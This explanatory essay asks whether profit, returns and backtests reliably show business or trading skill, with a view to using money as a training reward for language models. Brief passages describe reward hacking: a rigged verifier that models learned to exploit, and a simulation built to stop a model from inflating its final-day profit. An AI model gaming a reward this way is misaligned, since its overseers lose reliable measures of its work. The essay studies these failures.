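# Markets, profit and backtests as measures of business and trading skill

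## Money as a score for skill

People usually judge businesses and traders by their revenue, profit and investment returns. Investors choose fund managers by past returns, company boards tie executives' pay to profit, and AI researchers now use the same figures to test language models and sometimes to train them. Each group treats money as evidence of an ability, such as picking shares or running a shop. Researchers in finance and statistics have long asked how reliable that evidence is. The answer matters to AI developers because their training methods work best when a computer can score a model's attempts without human help, and profit appears to be such a score.

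### How a model learns from a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that scores an attempt at a task without a person judging its quality. Verification is straightforward for math problems with known answers. The verifier in *Learning to Correct* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, finds the final boxed expression in the model's output, rewrites it in a standard form and checks whether it equals the reference answer. It gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

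Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns such scores into training. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe the common form, which runs in four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers to it, say eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
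3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same score, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

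The loop uses an outcome reward, a training signal computed only from the final result, so it doesn't assess the reasoning. A process check instead judges how someone reached a decision, regardless of the result. Gupta and Joshi note that training on outcomes reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it should have rejected.

Verifiers make mistakes even in mathematics. A program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit that the survey cites, four set-ups of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in another form. Training can still work despite many errors if they are random. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72% on a standard maths test, compared with 76% without the flips. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do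 far more damage. When researchers rigged a verifier for arithmetic problems to wrongly reward the keyword "python", first-try accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was not rigged.

### The appeal of money

Most paid work has no objective test of quality. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 observed in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) that a program can test whether code runs, but no objective test shows whether a financial analysis is any good. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work consists of. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). InvestmentNews reported in *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) that one listing offered experienced financial advisers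 $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio or plans a retirement.

A money score would make much of that spending unnecessary, because the till or the broker's statement already records it as a number, and reading it costs almost nothing. It also comes from people with something at stake. Paying a shop means giving up money that could have gone elsewhere, unlike giving it five stars out of politeness. And anyone can see that an account has grown without knowing what good trading looks like.

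The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) stress that last property in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that expert grading limits what a model can learn, because the model cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want rewards that measure an action's effects in the world, and profit, sales and income are among the many they list. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, make a similar case for commerce, where a cleared payment or an arrived shipment confirms that something happened. They work at Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The trading firm Susquehanna has an interest in it too, and its speaker Nazari (2025), in *Financial Markets*, presented markets as the "ultimate testbed" for intelligence. If these authors are right, a model could learn to run a shop or trade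 shares without an expert grading its work, much as other models learned algebra.

### What the figures mean

Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is revenue minus costs, and someone has to decide what counts as a cost. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI models buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Profit in the simulation is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, spoiled stock, compensation for short deliveries, operating costs and a reserve for customers whose orders have shrunk. Stock still in the warehouse on the last day counts as an asset, unless it will spoil before anyone is likely to buy it.

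A return is the gain or loss on an investment as a share of the money put in, so $1,000 that becomes $1,100 has returned 10%. Whether 10% is good depends on what the money could have earned elsewhere. The benchmark return is what a simple alternative, usually a market index, earned over the same period, and the excess return is the investor's return minus the benchmark return. If the index rose 12%, an investor who earned 10% has an excess return of minus two percentage points and would have done better by buying the index.

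A business can also have a benchmark. Bansal and colleagues wrote a fixed buying rule that uses a formula to order inventory based on recent sales. It made $6,412 a quarter on average, and only three of the 16 AI models they tested beat it. A model that made $5,000 in a quarter would have been profitable but still done worse than the rule.

The Sharpe ratio adjusts returns for risk. It divides the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what safe government debt pays) by the standard deviation of those excess returns, which measures how widely they scatter. If a trader averages 0.8% a month while government bills pay 0.3%, and the standard deviation is 2.5%, the monthly ratio is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2. Analysts usually quote an annual ratio, which is the monthly one multiplied by the square root of 12, or about 0.69 here. Some subtract a stated benchmark return instead of the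 risk-free rate. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* points out that the ratio penalises large gains as heavily as large losses, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, warn that it can mislead when returns are lopsided or include rare extremes.

### A known amount and a proven skill

Accountants and brokers can usually establish how much a person, firm or model earned. It is harder to tell whether the earnings show skill, meaning a way of making decisions that would beat a simple alternative on average if the same kind of situation recurred. For example, a cleared payment proves that a customer paid, but not that the seller was skilled.

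The gap between the two questions is small for maths problems, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps but will seldom do so across thousands of different problems. The gap can be very wide when the measure is money, and an invented example shows why.

A landlord owns twenty ice cream kiosks on a seafront and wants to offer a second site to the best operator, judged by profit. Ines, who runs one of the kiosks, made $29,000 this summer, the most of any operator, while the average was $20,000. The landlord's accountant checked the books and confirmed her figure.

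Comparing Ines with her neighbours removes the luck that all twenty kiosks shared, such as the sunshine. It leaves the luck that fell on one kiosk alone, such as a coach party stopping there or a rival's freezer breaking. If such accidents move a kiosk's profit with a standard deviation of $5,000, an operator of exactly average ability would finish $9,000 or more above the average about one summer in 28. Designers of maths tasks can often remove this kind of noise. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes deleting the options from multiple-choice questions so that the model could not gain by guessing at random. Nobody can remove the luck from a summer's trade or a share price, which is why *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls market rewards "verifiable but inherently noisy".

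A formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey gives a sense of how much noise weakens the signal a learner gets from its rewards. The formula defines J as 1 minus the chance that a verifier rewards a bad attempt, minus the chance that it rejects a good one. J equals the gap between the average reward for good attempts and the average reward for bad ones, so it is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. In the maths experiment with 40% of its rewards flipped, J was 0.2. Suppose a verifier rewards every trade that makes money, and that good trades make money 55% of the time and bad ones 50%. J is then 0.05, a quarter of its value in the maths experiment, even though many traders would be pleased with an edge of that size. These percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores how much each trade gains or loses.

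Odds of one summer in 28 would be decent evidence for Ines if the landlord had picked out Ines's kiosk in the spring and then waited. Instead, the landlord looked at twenty results in the autumn and took the highest. Even if all twenty operators were equally able, the luckiest would finish at least $9,000 above the average, as Ines did, in about half of all summers.

The same selection effect is stronger in trading, because a trader can make new attempts with almost no effort. A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past data. The data used to choose the rule are in-sample, and data kept aside to test it are out-of-sample. Bailey and colleagues calculated that if a researcher tries ten worthless rules on one year of data and keeps the best, the winner will have an in-sample Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 on average, but an expected ratio of zero out-of-sample. Choosing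 a rule because it fits the accidents of past data is called backtest overfitting. A client who sees only the winning backtest cannot tell that the researcher discarded nine others.

Suppose, though, that Ines really is good. She noticed that the four o'clock ferry brings families, and she stocks and staffs for it. Over the winter the ferry company moves its landing to the far end of the bay. Her record was honest and her skill was real, but neither will help the second site much next summer. Statisticians call this non-stationarity, meaning that the process that produces the data changes, so past frequencies stop holding. Keeping some data aside doesn't help when all of it dates from before the move. A longer record can make matters worse, even though it usually helps separate skill from luck, because ten summers of accounts would mostly describe the seafront before the move. Even Nazari,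 who argues for markets as a testbed, concedes that they expose "how rarely" models generalise when conditions change.

The remaining problem arises when the landlord announces the prize in advance. Next year every operator knows that profit up to 30 September decides who gets the new site. Ines skips the freezer's $2,000 service, switches to cheaper cream and sends the trainee home. Her profit really does rise, but the regulars who noticed the cream will go elsewhere in June. Bansal and colleagues saw the same risk in their simulated wholesaler. They included the reserve for lost customers and the write-down of unsaleable stock in the profit figure to stop a model from improving its last day's result at the expense of the days after it.

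This problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes it beside the original: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between a measure and what it stood for once people or models optimise the measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns regularities that were real to begin with. On the seafront, higher profit may well have gone with better management for years before the landlord's prize broke the connection.

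Some writers use the term more widely. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, separates several mechanisms behind the law, one of which requires no change in behaviour. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will tend to be disappointed because height and ability are imperfectly correlated. Something similar happened when the landlord picked the top kiosk out of twenty. Different mechanisms need different remedies. Averaging over ten summers would shrink luck's part in Ines's lead to about a third of its size, but it would not correct for the skipped service, which raises her profit every September until the freezer fails.

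## What a profit record can prove in theory

Over ten summers, luck would still affect Ines's average profit about a third as much as it affects a single summer's profit, because the random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of observations, and 1 divided by √10 is 0.32. The same rule determines how long an investor must watch a trader before the returns become good evidence of skill, which is usually decades for a good fund manager.

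### How many years it takes

A t-statistic is an average divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If a trader has no edge over the benchmark, the t-statistic of the trader's excess returns will be above 2 in only about one record in 44. Researchers therefore treat a t-statistic of about 2 as reasonable evidence that something besides luck produced the result.

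Suppose a trader's excess returns average m per period, with a standard deviation of s, over n periods. The standard error of the average is s/√n, so

t = m ÷ (s/√n) = (m/s) × √n

The fraction m/s is the Sharpe ratio, measured here against the benchmark. Pav (2021) remarks in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio* that most practitioners seem unaware that the ratio is a t-statistic on a different scale. For a yearly Sharpe ratio, n is the number of years, and t is roughly the ratio times the square root of n.

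A manager with a true ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 16 years to reach an expected t of 2, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. Recording returns daily doesn't shorten that time. Sixteen years contain about 4,032 trading days, but the daily ratio is 0.5/√252, or 0.0315, and 0.0315 × √4,032 is again 2.

Even 16 years gives the manager little better than an even chance of passing the test, because the actual t will vary around 2 with a standard deviation of about 1. Researchers planning a study usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires a t beyond 1.96 in either direction. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the expected t must be about 0.84 higher, or 2.8. The number of years needed is 2.8 squared divided by the ratio squared, or about 31 years for a ratio of 0.5.

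| True yearly ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

A one-sided test checks only whether the manager is better than the benchmark. It lowers the critical value to 1.645, which shortens the record needed from 31 years to about 25. Pav imagines a hedge fund manager whose investors threaten to run such a test after one year. The manager would fail more often than not if their true ratio were below 1.65, a level Pav considers very good.

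The record must be longer if returns are correlated over time, as they may be in a fund that holds rarely traded assets and estimates their prices. Under Pav's correction, a correlation of 0.2 between one period's return and the next reduces a t of 2 to about 1.63, so the record must be one and a half times as long to compensate. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) provides reference tables for the same adjustment. Correlation also makes the usual conversion from monthly to yearly Sharpe ratios unreliable. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002), Lo warned against routinely multiplying by √12.

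A more serious problem is that the record may not include rare, large losses. For example, a hypothetical fund that sells insurance against a market crash might beat its benchmark by 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and trail it by 49.5% in the other, so that its average excess return is zero. It has a 55% chance of going five years without a crash. During those years its excess returns hardly vary, so its Sharpe ratio and t-statistic are very high. Both are calculated using a standard deviation estimated from the record, which understates the fund's risk when the record doesn't include a crash.

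An investor may also want to know whether the true ratio is above some threshold higher than zero. Suppose a manager's observed ratio is 1. Ignoring corrections for lopsided returns, 2.7 years of such results would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero, but showing that it is above 0.5 would take 10.8 years. The required time is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the observed ratio and the threshold. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) reports such a calculation for 33 investment indices. At 95% confidence, 29 had a ratio above zero, but only nine had one above 0.5.

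### Making more bets

A trader can shorten the wait by making more decisions of the same quality. If a trader wins 55% of even-money bets, the average gain per bet is 0.1 of the stake and the standard deviation is almost 1. The ratio of gain to standard deviation is therefore about 0.1 per bet, and it takes 400 bets to reach an expected t of 2. That takes 16 years at 25 bets a year, but about two months at 2,500 a year. Recording returns daily doesn't shorten the wait, because it only divides the results of the same few decisions into smaller pieces.

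The calculation requires the bets to be independent. A trader who buys 100 technology shares because interest rates seem likely to fall has made something closer to one bet than to 100. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, N bets carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 simultaneous bets carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and adding more bets cannot raise that number above ten.

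*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026), a study of trading strategies proposed by language models, similarly concludes that certifying a moderate edge in a strategy that trades infrequently takes decades of out-of-sample data or many separate bets. A fund manager who makes one large judgement about the economy each year provides far fewer separate tests of skill than a maths benchmark with thousands of problems.

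### What a passed test means

An unskilled manager has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. This is different from the chance that a manager who passed is unskilled, which is what an investor wants to know. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate of how common skill is among managers.

An investor applies the one-sided 5% test to each of 1,000 hypothetical managers with ten-year records. Fifty of them have a true ratio of 0.5, and the other 950 have a true ratio of zero.

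- Among the skilled managers, the expected t is 0.5 × √10, or 1.58. This is slightly below the bar of 1.645, so about 47% of them pass, which is 24 people.
- Among the unskilled managers, 5% pass, which is 47 or 48 people.

About 71 managers pass, and 24 of them are skilled, so passing raises the probability that a manager is skilled from 5% to about 33%. The test also rejects 26 of the 50 skilled managers.

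Tightening the test to the 1% level raises the share of skilled managers among those who pass to about 55%, but only 11 of the 50 skilled managers pass. Doubling the records to 20 years at the original 5% level gives a share of 43%. The assumed share of skilled managers in the whole group matters more than either change. If half of all managers were skilled, 90% of those who passed the original ten-year test would be skilled. Two investors who apply the same test to the same record can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both can be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs.

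An investor can also use the exact t instead of only checking whether it passes the threshold. In this example, a manager who barely passes has only a 17% chance of being skilled. Skill becomes more likely than luck at a t of about 2.65, which corresponds to an observed ratio of 0.84 over the decade. The skilled managers' true ratio is 0.5, so the investor should expect even a skilled manager with an observed ratio of 0.84 to do worse after being hired.

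### Survivors and the number of starters

The Bayesian calculation depends on how many people took part, which observers who see only the successful businesses often don't know. Suppose 1,000 people each flip a fair coin once a year, and heads counts as a winning year. The chance that a particular person wins ten years running is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62%.

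The economist Armen Alchian used a larger version of this example, borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. (The standard formula gives slightly lower figures, about 78 and 8.) He concluded that one can infer nothing from a firm's hundred-year survival "until the number of original participants is known", and that even then one needs to know how large, risky and frequent its commitments were.

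Alchian mainly argues that an economy can select suitable behaviour even when nobody understands why it is suitable, not that business is a lottery. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, though none of them planned well. Alchian observes that we might call these survivors wise when they were only lucky. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would keep going.

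In Alchian's account, firms survive by realising positive profits, which means actually making money, for whatever reason. They don't have to make as much as possible. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, who may all be performing poorly. So profit may show that a shop is better run than the others on its street without showing that it is run well.

In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger argument that firms which fail to maximise profits will tend to lose their resources to firms that do, so economists may assume that the surviving firms behave as if they maximised profits. Others extended the argument to investors, reasoning that traders who forecast better than the rest will accumulate wealth, and that their forecasts will count for more in prices. If this is right, wealth is a rough measure of forecasting ability, given enough time.

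For firms, the argument can fail because of chance or changing prices. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the theory, describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which the firms most likely to survive are not the ones that maximise expected profit. An owner who maximises expected profit takes money out as dividends and leaves a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust. In another model, by Blume and Easley, prices change as firms grow and shrink, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. The argument works better for investors, and a theory of betting explains why.

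### When wealth is a fair score for forecasts

Suppose a bookmaker pays even money every day on whether some event will happen. Ruth correctly believes the chance is 60%, while Tomas believes it is 50%. Each splits their whole wealth between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. Ruth puts 60% on yes and 40% on no, so her wealth grows by a fifth when the event happens and falls by a fifth when it doesn't. Tomas always breaks even.

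Someone who bets a share b of their wealth on the outcome that occurs, at odds that pay o for each unit staked, multiplies their wealth by b × o. The logarithm of that growth is log b + log o. Everyone who faces the same odds has the same log o. The log b term is the forecaster's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

The log score is a proper score: forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. So people who want to maximise the expected growth of the logarithm of their wealth should bet in proportion to their beliefs. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. When two people follow it at the same odds, the difference in their log growth equals the difference in their total log scores, so the better forecaster tends to get richer without anyone having to grade the forecasts.

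A proper score rewards good forecasts on average, but luck can still decide the result over 100 bets. If the event happens on 60 days out of 100, Ruth ends up with 7.5 times her starting wealth. But there is about an 18% chance that it happens on 55 days or fewer, and then she finishes behind Tomas even though her forecast was exactly right.

The equality between wealth and score also depends on how people bet. Ruth's Kelly stake amounts to a net bet of 20% of her wealth on yes, and with 60 correct days it multiplies her wealth by 7.5. If she bets 40% instead, the same forecasts leave her with 78% of the money she started with.

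Profit measures accuracy relative to the price, so Ruth's accurate forecast would earn her nothing if the bookmaker's odds already implied a 60% chance. The comparison between two traders also fails if they face different odds or fees, if one withdraws money to live on, or if their own trades move the price. Traders usually choose which events to bet on, while a forecasting contest can give everyone the same questions.

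Ranking people by wealth also favours recklessness. If Ruth follows the Kelly rule and wins all ten bets, she ends with 1.2^10, or 6.2, times her starting money. Someone who stakes everything each time and wins all ten ends with 1,024 times their starting money. If 1,000 such gamblers with no forecasting ability enter the contest, there is a 62% chance that at least one wins all ten bets and finishes far above the most that Ruth's method could produce.

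### Which traders a market selects

In a real market, traders' own bets set the prices, rather than a bookmaker. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works out when Friedman's argument holds there. Its main positive result is for complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event. If traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, those with persistently wrong beliefs eventually lose all their wealth.

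The reason is similar to the one in the betting example. Each trader sells claims on futures they think impossible to buy more claims on futures they think likely. Only the trader with correct beliefs holds claims on the future that arrives. The lecture notes *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* trace the result to a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one person assigned to everything that happened divided by the probability another person assigned to it. For two Kelly bettors who start with equal money, that ratio equals the ratio of their wealth.

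A patient trader can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, the trader with the highest survival index outlasts the others. For repeated independent events, the index is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (the weight given to next year's consumption relative to this year's) minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. The penalty is the average log score the trader loses by not knowing the true probabilities. Suppose each year's event is a fair coin toss. A trader who knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95 gets an index of −0.051. A trader who thinks heads has a 60% chance pays a penalty of 0.020, but with a discount factor of 0.98 gets an index of −0.041. The second trader ends up with all the wealth by saving more, despite being wrong about the coin.

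The result can fail even among equally patient traders if markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade claims on some events. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Rational traders respond by consuming more now and saving less. That is the best choice for them, but the economy's wealth gradually shifts to the optimists as a result.

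*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) found that the selection argument has limits even in complete markets. The argument holds if either the economy's total resources or traders' relative risk aversion stays below some ceiling, but the paper concluded that it cannot be extended much beyond those two cases. Relative risk aversion measures how reluctant people are to gamble a given share of their consumption. If it can rise without limit, two traders may disagree more and more about the future but bet too little on the disagreement for either to be ruined.

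These theorems also concern an unlimited future, while clients and employers look at a few years. Over short periods, mistaken beliefs can raise returns. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model in which wrong beliefs lead some traders to take extra risk and therefore earn more on average than rational traders, so an observer who sees only average returns would rank them first.

### Why the very top may be less skilled

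In the example with 1,000 managers, a higher t always makes skill more likely because the example assumes that luck follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Extreme luck is so rare in that distribution that an extreme result points strongly to skill. If luck follows a different distribution, a higher t may not make skill more likely.

Suppose half of all firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and each firm's performance is its skill plus luck. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a firm that performs at 1.6 has a 75% chance of being skilled, and one that performs at 10 is almost certain to be. If luck instead follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, where extreme values are far more common, a performance of 1.6 still implies a 72% chance of skill, but a performance of 10 implies only 55%. At 100 the chance is barely above one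 half, because a result that large is almost entirely luck and one extra point of skill makes it only slightly more likely.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated how this affects which firms survive. They created 50 firms with the same two levels of skill and replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms each period. Each firm's luck was drawn once, when it entered, and stayed fixed. When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising. With the heavy-tailed distribution, it rose at first, then fell back towards one half, and firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When luck was redrawn every period, selection worked with both distributions, because a firm had to stay out of the bottom 10% through many separate draws to survive.

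Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a related model in 2012, in which success makes further success more likely. A song that gets early listeners may climb the charts, which brings it more listeners. The strength of this feedback varies, and the observer cannot see it. A very high result suggests that the feedback was strong, so early luck probably contributed a lot. Performers just below the top are less likely to have had strong feedback, so their expected skill can be higher.

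Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, illustrate the model with 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 had a next single that peaked, on average, between 40 and 45. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. A label that wants future hits might therefore do better to sign acts from the second group, although the next chart position is an imperfect measure of talent.

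Denrell and Liu say in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, that the 2012 mechanism depends on the observer not knowing how strong the feedback is. When everyone knows that it is strong, expected quality can instead be lowest for middling outcomes, because a product with a middling market share may have had an early advantage and gained little from it. Denrell and Liu found that audience ratings dipped at middling ticket sales for action and adventure films, but not for dramas, where feedback is weaker.

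How far this applies to traders depends on the kind of luck involved. Much of the luck in daily share returns is new each day, so a long record of many bets is better evidence of skill. Borrowing works more like the hidden feedback in the 2012 model. If some traders borrow heavily and an observer can't see it, the highest returns in a given year will come mostly from heavy borrowers whose bets happened to pay off. The Sharpe ratio removes much of this advantage by dividing excess return by its standard deviation, provided the record includes bad periods as well as good ones.

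### Skill relative to a model of risk

Suppose now that the record is long enough to rule out luck, and that only one manager was ever considered. The fund returned 12% a year while its index returned 9% and government bills paid 3%, so its excess return is three percentage points. But investors generally expect higher returns from riskier holdings, so before anyone can call the excess return skill, they must choose how to estimate what the fund should have earned for the risks it took.

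The best-known way to adjust a return for risk is the capital asset pricing model. It measures a fund's risk by its beta, which is how much the fund tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The expected return is the rate on government bills plus beta times the market's return above that rate. If bills pay 3%, the market returns 9% and the fund returns 12%, a fund with a beta of 1 has an expected return of 9%, so the manager has added three percentage points. With a beta of 1.5, the expected return is 3 + 1.5 × 6 = 12%, and the manager has added nothing, because a client could have had the same return by borrowing money to buy more of the index.

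Other models include other risks. Some predict a higher return from shares in small companies, for example, so a manager who seems skilled under one model may look ordinary under another. Any test of whether a return is too high is also a test of the model that defines how high it should be. When a fund beats the model, either the manager has skill or the model has left out a risk, and the return alone doesn't show which. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and Eugene Fama made it well known in the debate over whether investors can beat the market.

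The crash insurer shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose it raises its prices and beats its benchmark by 1% in an ordinary month, with the same rare loss of 49.5%. It then earns about half a percentage point a month on average, crashes included. One analyst may credit the manager with finding customers who overpay for insurance. Another may reply that few people would accept the chance of losing half their money in a crash, when their jobs and houses are also at risk, without being paid for it. A longer record would measure the average more precisely, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about how much an investor should earn for bearing that loss.

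## The records of fund managers and day traders

Most studies of fund managers avoid the disagreement about what investors should earn for bearing risk by comparing each fund with a mix of passive portfolios that carries similar risks. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) uses a blend of the whole US market, small companies' shares and "value" shares, whose prices are low relative to the companies' accounting value. A fund's alpha is its average return above that of the blend that matches its holdings.

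A mutual fund pools clients' money, and an active fund pays a manager to choose the investments. All investors together own the whole market, so if passive investors earn the market return before costs, active investors must earn it too, on average. Some active investors can beat the market only if others trail it, and costs then reduce their returns. Fama and French's data on funds from January 1984 to September 2006 are consistent with this. Weighted by size, the funds trailed the benchmark by 0.81% a year after costs. Before the expenses they charged clients, they beat it by 0.13% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

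Recent results are no better for clients. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which sells indices and so has an interest in the result, publishes a regular scorecard of active funds. Its *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, after 79% did so in 2025. The 2025 figure was the fourth-worst in 25 years, according to Genuine Impact's *The Limits of Performance Persistence*. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* notes that 95.0% of US share funds trailed a broader index over the 20 years to 2025.

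Fees explain only part of this. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of large-company accounts run for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. Most managers can trail before fees because the zero-sum rule applies to the total money invested, while the scorecards count every fund equally, whatever its size. If a few giant companies produce most of the market's gains, for example, the many funds that hold less of them than the index does will fall behind.

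A fund manager's result against an index over one year also depends heavily on which types of share happen to do well and which types that kind of fund usually holds. In the first half of 2026, smaller companies beat the S&P 500 by 14 percentage points, and Ganti and colleagues suggest that large-company managers could have gained by holding some of them. Only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index in the same six months.

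### Simulating managers without skill

Some of the 3,156 funds in Fama and French's sample would have had excellent records by luck alone. As Cochrane, a finance economist, explains in notes on the paper, the variation in returns over time indicates how widely luck would spread the funds' averages, and any wider spread is evidence of skill. Fama and French measured the spread due to luck in five steps:

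1. They estimated each fund's alpha and its t-statistic from the fund's monthly returns.
2. They subtracted the estimated alpha from each of the fund's monthly returns. The adjusted fund kept its good and bad months, but its alpha over the whole record was exactly zero.
3. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the sample, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund. Some funds now looked good and others bad purely because of which months came up.
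4. They recalculated every fund's t-statistic and ranked the results.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 until they had 10,000 simulated rankings, and compared these with the real one.

Using the same months for every fund matters because funds own many of the same shares and tend to do well or badly together.

| Position in the ranking | Average simulated t | Actual t after costs | Actual t before expenses |
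|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

The simulation of returns after costs assumes that every manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. The real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year while they were in the sample, but about 92% of the simulations produced a better 90th percentile. Only about the top 3% of real funds did as well as their simulated counterparts. Fama and French estimate that these top funds together had a true alpha of about zero, so a client could have expected to do equally well in a large, low-cost index fund.

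Before expenses, the funds' actual results are more spread out at both ends than luck alone would produce, so some managers seem to add value and others to destroy it. Fama and French then repeated the simulation after giving each fund a true alpha drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of 1.25% a year best matched the actual spread, which implies that about one manager in six adds more than 1.25% a year before expenses.

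Luck has a much larger effect on a single fund's record. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was about 3.4% a year, so skill accounts for only about 12% of the variance in measured alphas. A typical fund with a measured alpha of 5% before expenses would have an expected true alpha of about 0.6%. After average expenses of about 1.3%, its clients should still expect to earn less than the benchmark.

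The benchmark affected the result, as the joint hypothesis problem implies it can. When Fama and French compared the funds with the market alone, the same data produced "what seems like strong evidence" that some managers covered their costs.

### Counting the skilled

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar method. They studied 1,788 US funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They estimated by simulation that luck would give nine funds a measured alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 funds had one.

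Fama and French attribute much of the difference to two choices. Kosowski and colleagues simulated each fund's luck separately, which understates how often many funds are lucky together, and required a five-year record, which excludes funds that failed sooner. The 95th percentile of real funds beat more than 99% of their simulations. When Fama and French reran the test for the same years but used the same randomly drawn months for every fund, the figure fell to 82%. It fell to 68% when they also applied their own inclusion rules, which admit shorter records. The evidence of skill was still stronger than in 1984–2006, perhaps because skilled managers later lost their edge or moved to hedge funds.

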